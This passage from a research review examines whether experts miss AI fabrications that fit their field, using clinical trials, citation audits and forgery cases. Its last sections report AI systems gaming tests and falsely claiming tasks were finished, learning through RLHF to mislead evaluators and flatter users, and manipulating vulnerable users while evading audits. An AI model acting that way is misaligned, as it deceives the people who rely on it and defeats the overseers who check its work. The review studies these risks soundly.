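| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 26 points lower than that group. An organisation that tests its checkers mostly on correct AI output could easily conclude that expertise makes no difference. But even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and there were only five of them.

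The radiologists in that experiment did not rate the mammograms without suggestions. A newer study by Chen and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, includes that comparison. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Among the cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers using the tool looked at these images for slightly less time and at slightly fewer places per second.

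When the tool instead marked something harmless, the readers were more likely to clear the patient correctly than when they worked alone (39% against 21%). They may have taken unmarked areas as safe while still judging the marked ones for themselves. If reading text is similar, a warning that an AI system leaves out, as happened with the blood clot in Biro's trial, would be more dangerous than a false claim it adds. But Biro's physicians missed the errors in the text about as often as the omissions, so the pattern may not hold there.

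### A case where better readers lost more

In its review of related work, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study with a contrary result. Povyakalo and colleagues studied the earlier technology of computer-aided detection, which marks possible cancers on mammograms. The technology raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal scans, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

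The best readers' 14.5-point drop is probably the most awkward finding for the view that expertise simply protects people. These readers had the most to lose, because they would have found many of the cancers that the computer missed. If the researchers picked them using the same readings that they then compared, some of the drop would also be regression to the mean. Even if the whole drop is real, the best readers could still have found more cancers than the others. The size of the drop therefore matters to an organisation deciding whether to give its best people an AI tool, but one choosing checkers needs to know who does best with the AI.

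Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but sometimes labelled it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy regardless of the label. Some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may therefore be a willingness to take advice from any source that seems competent.

### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

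In these trials, the experts knew the field but not the particular patient, scan or study. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), however, in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge AI answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. The researchers planted no errors because the AI system made enough of its own. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience first helped sort the errors in 68 answers into 20 types, including fabricated citations and invented technical terms. Ten others then assessed answers about their own papers.

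Without help, the ten scientists noticed answers that were wrong or incomplete. The list of error types appeared to help them find problems they had missed, especially subtle fabrications and citation errors. This may be because authors remember what they did better than they remember which papers they cited.

Personal experience can expose an error. In one example, someone asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. The AI system described one test and noted that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. A developer of language systems judged that the answer lacked important detail. A scientist who knew the project saw that the answer had left out the main early test, and that the engineers had learned most of their lessons from the tests it omitted.

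That is a single example, and the three scientists who built the list also wrote the paper. It also gives no miss rate because, as with Crichton's newspaper anecdotes, nobody can count the errors that everyone overlooked.

### Which comparisons the trials allow

The table sets out what each trial can contribute to the three readings of the hypothesis.

| Who checked | What was false | Missed or wrongly accepted | Less expert or out-of-field comparison | Reading it can test |
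|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 neuroscientists (Luo and colleagues) | Results in one of two abstracts | 37% of choices, with guessing at 50% | Neuroscientists who felt less expert | Expert-versus-outsider, very weakly |
| 418 to 522 reviewers per paper (Schroter and colleagues) | Nine major errors of method per paper | 67% to 71% of major errors | None | None |
| 20 primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | 4 of 18 AI drafts | 65% to 75% of physicians per error | None | None |
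| 46 dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Some AI answers | 35% of right answers given up | None for resisting wrong advice | Fit, indirectly |
| 44 physicians with AI training (Qazi and colleagues) | AI advice on 3 of 6 cases | 24% of leading diagnoses wrong, against 10% with sound advice | None | None |
| 28 pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | Some AI estimates | About 7% of assessments wrongly overturned | Less experienced experts | Expert-versus-outsider, within one profession |
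| 27 radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40 suggestions | 80%, 75% and 55%, from least to most experienced | Less experienced radiologists | Expert-versus-outsider, within one profession |
| 10 mammogram readers (Chen and colleagues) | Cancers the AI did not mark | 61%, against 29% unaided | None | None |
| 10 scientists (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Errors in answers about their papers | Not measured | One developer, while building the list | None reliably |

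The miss rates are not comparable because they have different denominators. In the citation trial, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, which is 35% of the 48 decisions in which this could have happened but only 2% of all 736 decisions. A rate such as the pathologists' 7% can sound reassuring or alarming depending on how often the AI was wrong.

The trials that compare people with different levels of experience mostly count against the idea that experts are more easily fooled than outsiders. Experienced radiologists accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than beginners, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Povyakalo's result complicates this, but it concerns how much worse readers did when they used a computer. All these comparisons are within one profession. Nobody seems to have tested outsiders on tasks such as reading mammograms, presumably because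 they would be expected to do badly. Outsiders would have a better chance with a list of references, because checking it requires searching more than medical knowledge.

To test whether fit affects how often experts catch errors, a trial would need to give the same experts some errors that fit their field and some that do not. None of these trials did so deliberately. The altered abstracts in BrainBench were all coherent, and the wrong mammogram ratings were incorrect categories on a scale. The citation trial comes closest, but it compared wrong answers by how well the sources seemed to support them, and an answer could seem well supported yet contradict what the physician had seen in practice.

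None of the trials can test the inside-versus-outside reading either, although testing it would be fairly easy. Chanda and colleagues could have given their dermatologists some questions about the heart, with the same mixture of right and wrong answers and citations. The dermatologists would surely know less cardiology, so they would start with fewer right answers to defend. They might also be more willing to admit they needed to look something up.

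The errors in these trials differ from the one the kidney specialist faced. These experts had to catch false findings, bad advice and missing warnings about things that existed. None of the trials with a measured miss rate planted an invented study in a list of real ones, so they do not show how often a specialist would approve one because it seemed familiar.

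## Cases from practice: false citations, invented quotations, clinical notes and forgeries

AI systems have given researchers plenty of citations to invented studies, and many of these citations have been published. They are the easiest AI fabrications to count, because a cited work either exists or does not.

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, published in Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a false citation that an AI system produced during an experiment. It is for a 2022 review of single-session interventions for mental health, by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology. No such article exists, but Schleider does study single-session interventions for teenagers, Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and some of their real titles use the same words. The volume number is plausible for 2022, and the page numbers are plausible for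 the volume. The DOI, the identifier that links to an article online, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

A psychologist who works on brief therapies would recognise almost every part of this reference, but could have shown it was fabricated by clicking the DOI.

### How many reach print

Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which makes reference-checking software, to check the references in more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software searched for each reference in scholarly databases and on the web. It then ranked the publications by how many serious faults their references had and how closely those faults resembled the ones AI systems make. Grounded AI had identified typical AI faults by having two AI models write 20,000 papers. Nature's news team checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand and found that 65 cited at least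 one work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the software had wrongly flagged genuine references. The team could not reach a conclusion on the remaining 13.

If a rate of 65 in about 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invented reference. The real number is probably higher, because the software found a few hundred more publications that looked somewhat suspicious.

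Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Most of the papers were preprints, which researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them. The team searched two large databases for each cited title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and repaired garbled titles, and a Google Scholar search found some of the rest. Such searches always miss some real but obscure works, so the team did not treat every missing title as a fabrication. The share of missing titles had been fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they took that earlier share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess above it as fabricated.

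By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of published biomedical papers and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of preprints mainly in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. With their method they can't identify which references were invented, but they also avoid accusing an author who cited a real article in a small Portuguese journal. They found that the increase came mostly from papers with a few bad references among many good ones. People likewise claimed to know invented finance terms most readily when a few were mixed in with many real ones.

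A third audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in The Lancet, found much lower figures. Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder. But the share of papers citing a nonexistent source rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

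The two audits produced very different estimates. In a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026), Topaz put the latest rate at 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. His team checked about 39 references per paper, which makes the rate roughly 1.4 per 10,000 references. Zhao's estimate for biomedical papers a few months earlier was 27 per 10,000 references. The gap may be partly because Topaz's team left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, a limitation that Practical Neurology mentions. An invented article has no PubMed identifier, so the audit presumably caught only fabricated references that carried the identifier of something else. Zhao's figure is probably the better guide to how common the problem is, and Topaz's to how fast it was growing.

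AI systems have since become much better at avoiding false citations. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still do. Invented references may therefore become less common, but specialists who encounter one will then have more reason to trust the system that produced it.

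### Who lets them through

Topaz began his audit because he had missed a fabricated reference in his own work. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, and because he studies AI and knew that chatbots make things up, he checked every reference. He revised the piece several times. The journal's editor then queried one of the references, which the chatbot had made up.

This is about the closest real case to that of the kidney specialist and her Danish study. Topaz knew his subject, knew about the danger and says he looked. His account does not explain how the reference got through. He may have found it familiar or checked the list before the chatbot added it.

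The editors of a journal on higher education, who had a good claim to know their field, also published false citations. At least nine of the 31 references in their editorial did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Some of the nine credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

Across the literature as a whole, though, authors who publish invented references are mostly less experienced. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each last author, often the senior one, had published by 2022. On arXiv, a preprint site for physics, mathematics and computing, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than those on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in the published biomedical papers.

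This may be good evidence that expertise protects people, but the number of fake references an author publishes depends on how many the AI system supplies as well as on how many the author misses. Suppose a junior researcher takes ten references from a chatbot for each paper and a professor takes two. If a fifth of the references are fake and both researchers miss half of the fakes, the junior researcher publishes one fake per paper and the professor publishes one every five papers, even though they are equally bad at checking. Zhao and colleagues think that inexperienced authors both use AI more and know the literature less well, and their data can't separate the two effects.

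### Scholars credited with works they did not write

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who detects fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that an article in the International Dental Journal had cited him. To his surprise, he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed the journal as Nature, where he had never published the work, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. He immediately suspected an AI system and reported the article.

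The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told Nature that ChatGPT had helped to identify possible references and that the authors had independently reviewed and verified all of them. He said the reference to Cabanac's work was a corrupted citation that someone had added by accident during drafting. Both statements can be true if the reference was added after the checking. The case is a weak example of experts accepting a false reference from their own field, since specialists in dental health have no particular reason to know the literature on fake papers.

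In the second case, the DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences published an article in November 2025 criticising websites where scientists discuss faults in published papers. The article's last author was the journal's editor-in-chief. Five of its 17 references do not seem to exist. One of them credits Ivan Oransky with a 2019 article in Nature called "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research". Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn and faulty research, so he could plausibly have written it, but he did not, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025).

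These two cases count against a strong form of the hypothesis, that people find it hardest to reject fabrications that fit their own history. Both inventions suited the supposed author very well. Readers who knew the subject accepted or overlooked them, but the two men whose pasts they misdescribed rejected them.

They had an advantage over most participants in experiments on false memories of their own past. Writing an article takes weeks, and few people forget having published one in Nature, so having no memory of it was strong evidence that the article was invented. They could also check a list of their own publications. Cabanac remembered the real preprint as well, so he could see what the AI system had distorted. People have much less evidence to check an invented remark at a workshop, or an invented decision about an age limit in March.

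Cabanac and Oransky are also unusually suspicious readers, since Cabanac detects fake papers for a living and Oransky runs a site that receives tips about fake references. A more serious problem is that fabrications go unreported when the people they name believe them. If a professor with 400 publications sees an invented one under her name and assumes it is a chapter she once co-wrote, she won't report it and no journalist will write about it. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references on arXiv named real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable genuine references. AI systems therefore tend to invent works for people who have more publications to remember. The cases of Cabanac and Oransky show that people can reject a well-fitting fabrication about themselves, but nobody knows how often they do.

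### A court filing and a newsletter

Courts also keep records of fabrications, because lawyers have to explain the ones they submit. In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for AI fabrications in an emergency motion. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that the firm listed about three dozen errors, including apparently invented passages attributed to real cases.

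Some of the false passages were close to the truth. The motion cited one real case for a finding that the defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version instead cited the case for cause for concern that a defendant "may move or conceal assets". A bankruptcy lawyer who remembered roughly what the case was about would have had little reason to object to the first version. The baseball experts similarly thought they had read "bunt" when the story had "sacrifice", but a court expects quotations to be exact.

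The firm trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" before it lets them use AI tools. According to the letter, whoever prepared the motion had not followed the firm's rules on AI, and its general review of citations also missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted them. Presumably both firms had lawyers who knew bankruptcy law, so expertise alone doesn't explain why only one noticed. The opposing lawyers had a client who stood to gain from any mistake they found.

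Peter Vandermeersch had even less excuse than the lawyers, as he more or less admitted. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis, then became its fellow for journalism and society and urged colleagues to keep AI under human oversight. In March 2026, NRC alleged that 15 of his 53 articles contained fabricated quotations, and he was soon suspended, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*.

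In a newsletter post, *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch explained that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and had written from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He called the quotations that language models produce "irresistible", and said that he had often warned colleagues about this. A quotation is probably irresistible to a journalist when it puts the point he already wants to make better than he could. That supports the fit reading, as far as one man's account of his own lapse can. But he describes failing to go back to the reports, not comparing the quotations with them and being taken in.

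One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted wrote about it in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). He had written up a special issue called Journalism 2050, and she co-hosts the podcast of the same name, so she could plausibly have said something like it. Unlike Cabanac, who rejected his reference at once, she spent many minutes searching for where she might have made a remark about "immersive knowledge". She also asked Google, whose AI summary sent her to someone else's speech. She concluded only after this search that, as far as she could tell, she had not said it.

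People who talk for a living can't remember every sentence they've said, so failing to remember this one was weak evidence that she hadn't said it. She could still doubt it because it sounded asinine to her. If the AI system had invented something cleverer, she might have believed it more readily.

### Notes of a doctor's own consultations

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor then has to approve an account of what they said and did that day. Fabrications in such notes closely resemble the invented decision about an age limit.

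In 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe for two months. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had them rate 356 of the notes, typically about four hours after the visit. The physicians reported that 41 notes (11.5%) contained something the scribe had made up. In one, the scribe wrote that a patient had diabetes, and in another it added an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. In one note, it inserted advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave, a false claim about the doctor's own conduct, though doctors commonly give such advice.

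Doctors can clearly catch such inventions, but nobody compared the notes with recordings, so the 41 notes are only those in which a doctor noticed one. If doctors noticed three-quarters of the affected notes, the true share was about 15%, and if they noticed a third, it was about 35%. Some of the 41 could also be false reports, since a doctor who had forgotten giving some advice might have thought the scribe invented it.

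These conditions were also better than usual, because the physicians had volunteered, knew they were looking for errors, and had the visits fresh in their minds. In everyday use, they left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged, though some of those may have needed no changes. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, while another changed 69.3%. Differences in the scribe's accuracy seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

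*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial that a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast ran with 100 clinicians in 2024. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% said they had seen fabrications, including invented allergies, medications and blood pressures. The others either had none or didn't notice them. The typical clinician used the scribe about twice a week for 16 weeks, which would produce about 32 notes. If 11.5% of notes contained a fabrication, as in California, that clinician would have had about a 98% chance of getting at least one. The two hospitals may have used different products, and clinicians may not have reported minor fabrications, but the calculation makes it doubtful that half of them really had notes without any.

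Memon and colleagues also report that the scribe sometimes leaned towards a particular diagnosis and its typical features. If it adds typical symptoms that the patient never mentioned, the doctor may well remember them too, just as the trainee therapists remembered symptoms they had never read. Neither trial tested whether doctors miss these errors more often than odd ones.

One Gold Coast doctor described being unsure about a long passage from the scribe: "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened". Without a memory of the whole consultation, the doctor was just trusting what the scribe had written. The passage would have gone into the record even though the doctor had no false memory of it and was not persuaded it was true, because checking it might take as long as writing the note.

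### Caught, missed or never read

Cases like these become public when one person misses a fabrication and another later finds it. When a specialist spots an invented study and deletes it from a draft, there is no public record. The known cases therefore can't show what share of fabrications checkers catch. If 100 reach print, checkers may have stopped 9,900 others or only ten.

Evidence conflicts on how many fabricated references journals catch before publication. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem references when publishers use it on submitted manuscripts as when it scans published work, which suggests that most are gone by publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. But Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references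 into journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao's team could follow only published papers, which excluded any manuscript that an editor like Johnston had rejected. Journals also reject many poor manuscripts for other reasons, which keeps out any fake references in them. Most likely, journals reject a good number of papers with fake references but seldom remove the fake references from the papers they accept.

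Many of the people who let a fabrication through probably never looked at it, so it is also hard to know whether they were deceived. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Reviewers are not usually asked to look up every reference, and an expert who skips the list has not shown that she is more easily fooled by fabrications that fit her field.

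Judges have had the same trouble in their own chambers. One American judge issued an opinion with AI errors in July 2025. According to the judge's explanation, which appears on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), staff had put an early draft on the court's docket before the usual checks. The citations had not reached the people responsible for checking them, so nobody had judged them to be plausible.

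Larger collections of cases don't solve this. The lawyer Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI fabrications had 712 entries in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Each entry shows that a lawyer or litigant was caught submitting false material, but very few of these people have a reason to be frank about how carefully they read it.

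### Two forgeries that experts had hoped to find

In two older cases, neither involving AI, experts certainly examined the fakes. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a Dutch art historian in his eighties, examined a painting of Christ at Emmaus and declared it a Vermeer, perhaps the finest. It was a forgery by Han van Meegeren. Most of Vermeer's known works are quiet domestic scenes, but an early biblical picture had turned up around 1900, and some scholars suspected that he had painted others under Italian influence. Van Meegeren forged one that fit this theory, with a composition that recalled Caravaggio. It also fit Bredius's own past, because decades earlier he had bought a religious allegory sold under another painter's name and recognised it as a Vermeer.

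In the same year, a young man brought a brass plate to Herbert Bolton, a historian at the University of California, Berkeley. Francis Drake was said to have left such a plate on the Californian coast in 1579 to claim the land for Queen Elizabeth, and Bolton had been telling his students for years to look for it. He announced that a long-lost treasure had apparently been found. In the 1970s, laboratory tests showed that the brass was modern. Historians later traced the plate to acquaintances of Bolton's, who seem to have meant it as a joke and then found it hard to admit what they had done.

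Both men accepted a fabrication that matched what they knew and what they had spent years hoping for. It is hard to say how much their knowledge contributed to the mistake. Most people today do not think the Emmaus looks much like a Vermeer, and Bredius knew the real ones as well as anybody. He may have used the theory about lost religious pictures to explain the differences because he hoped the painting was real.

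Other experts were not convinced. An agent for the art dealer Joseph Duveen saw the Emmaus in Paris and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". Reginald Haselden, who looked after manuscripts at the Huntington Library in California, published his doubts about the plate within months. Members of the public could not judge for themselves and largely believed what Bredius and Bolton told them.

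Laboratory tests did not expose these forgeries at first, either. Van Meegeren mixed his paint with a synthetic resin and baked it, which made it hard enough to pass the usual test for old oil paint. A metallurgist at Columbia University examined Drake's plate in 1938 and pronounced it genuine.

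## The argument that training leaves the errors reviewers miss

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, and some researchers think this could leave behind the errors that people are worst at noticing. Nobody sets out to make a system's fabrications suit a kidney specialist, the way Van Meegeren painted his forgery to suit a theory experts already held.

### How approval becomes a reward

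The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model or use AI systems for some of the comparisons.

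A common kind of reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), such that

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(y′)])

If two scores differ by one point, people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The score reflects what people prefer, whether or not they are right. If raters prefer a summary of eleven studies, one of them invented, to a summary of ten real ones, the invented study raises the score.

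Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the AI Security Institute in Britain, build on this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They discuss plans to have AI agents do research on AI safety, setting aside the possibility that the agents deliberately sabotage it. They worry that training on human feedback makes research look correct to the people who judge it. On some tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so research can look correct when it is wrong. The errors that remain after training will be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even though nobody meant to deceive them.

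The argument depends on raters' mistakes being systematic. Raters are often careless. In *Aligning to Illusions*, for example, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. But in a separate experiment, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal. Random mistakes mostly weaken the signal, while a shared tendency to approve errors that fit the field would make it favor those errors.

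### What survives review

Suppose errors of a given type make up a share p of all errors at the start, and reviewers catch each one with probability q. After one round of review, that type's share of the surviving errors is proportional to p(1 − q). After n independent rounds, it is proportional to

p(1 − q)^n

Suppose an AI makes 100 fabrications, 50 that seem odd and 50 that fit the reviewers' own field and past, and that reviewers catch 90% of the odd ones and 40% of the fitting ones in each round.

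| Rounds of review | Odd errors left | Fitting errors left | Fitting errors as a share of those left | Share reviewers would catch next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 86% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18 | 97% | 41% |

Review cuts the total from 100 errors to 18.5, and even the fitting errors fall from 50 to 18. But the reviewers' catch rate drops from 65% to 41%, although they are as careful as before. The specialist also sees fewer ridiculous errors, which might have made her look harder at the next paragraph.

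The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each round is independent, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases. If reviewers catch 80% of one half of the fitting errors and none of the other half, they still catch 40% overall in the first round, but 26 fitting errors remain after the second round instead of 18.

A more important assumption is that selection acts separately on each type of error. An editor can delete a single invented study, but training has to change how often the model invents them in future, and it may not distinguish between types as neatly as the table does. If penalties for odd inventions make a model less likely to invent anything, inventions that fit the checker's field and past will also become rarer, and the proportions may hardly change.

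### Whether the model can find the right answer

The table also leaves out correct answers, which compete with errors during training. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of fitting errors and 10% of odd ones, and each round of training changes how common each kind of answer is in proportion to its approval rate. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the model can do the task.

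| | Correct | Fitting errors | Odd errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task the model can often do, before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The same task after two rounds | 87% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Task the model can't do, before training | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The same task after two rounds | 0% | 97% | 3% |

Fitting errors become less common on the first task, because correct answers displace them, but nearly double on the second. In general, a kind of answer becomes more common if people approve it more often than the average answer.

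Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. If training works perfectly, the probability that the trained model gives an answer is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability before training and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. If r is the logarithm of an answer's approval rate and β is n, this gives the same formula as for surviving errors, with correct answers included. A trait becomes more common exactly when it goes together with higher values of e^(βr) among the untrained model's answers. Training of this kind can therefore amplify a tendency but can't create one. If a model never invents studies, approval has nothing to amplify.

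Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict human approval. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Keeping the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement with the wrong answer more common on those questions and less common on the others.

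### An experiment on misleading answers, and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

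| Task | What training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Predicted verdicts of people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it changed their errors in the way Bowkis and colleagues would expect. Before training, the story model sometimes fabricated nonsensical evidence. Afterwards its fabrications were more convincing, and one evaluator who accepted an answer cited its invented statistics. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. Wrong programs also contained fewer of the slips that evaluators looked for first.

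The evaluators were not specialists, and nobody measured whether the errors they missed fitted what they already knew. But the result seemed to show that ordinary training on approval could make people much more likely to accept wrong answers, even when they were looking for errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the stories. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

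They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Their rerun covered only the second row of the table and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. So the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% may still be largely sound, although it came from rewarding passes on two easy tests, not from human ratings.

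Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted online, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is fair, because a specialist who approves a summary without opening the papers is in much the same position as that reward model. But the original language model usually lacked the necessary text too, which made its task like the impossible one in the earlier table. Together, the two experiments suggest that rewarding approval is most dangerous when the model can't find the answer and the judge doesn't look at the source.

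Models are still given tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of cases.

Other work has found that RLHF can make language more misleading, but has not measured whether people believe more falsehoods. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes training after which more than 80% of a model's answers received a perfect satisfaction rating. In a test on political topics, empty rhetoric rose by about 6% and unverified claims by about 4%.

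### Errors that fit one user

These experiments concern what people in general approve of. A system that remembers a particular specialist might also come to make errors that fit her beliefs and past.

This could happen if she both asks the questions and rates the answers. When a rater shares a misconception with the person asking, an answer that repeats it looks right to both. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions, but they did not test this. The newsletter Interconnects calls the practice a probable cause of sycophancy and says researchers have not studied it enough.

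Ordinary users rate answers to their own questions. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became too sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, memory changes and other improvements may have caused the problem together. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, OpenAI also noted that memory can increase sycophancy, though not consistently.

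Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real specialists may be much less predictable than simulated users, but the experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to behave differently with different people, so an auditor who samples a few users might miss the manipulation.

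A system's errors can also fit a user without further training, because the model's input includes stored notes about the user. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, and they later asked the model a question about it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no history switched to the answer the misconception implied. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, given either the full conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems.

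| Questions | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral dilemmas | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The memory systems store short notes, which can keep a misconception but omit the assistant's objection to it. In another test, on moral questions with Mem0, the model switched 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%.

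For a kidney specialist, the increases in the top row matter most, and they are small. When stored beliefs were true, they changed 38–43% of wrong answers on science and medicine into right ones. A specialist's beliefs about her field are mostly true, so memory could well make her assistant more accurate overall. But the errors it added would be ones she already believed, so she would have little reason to question them.

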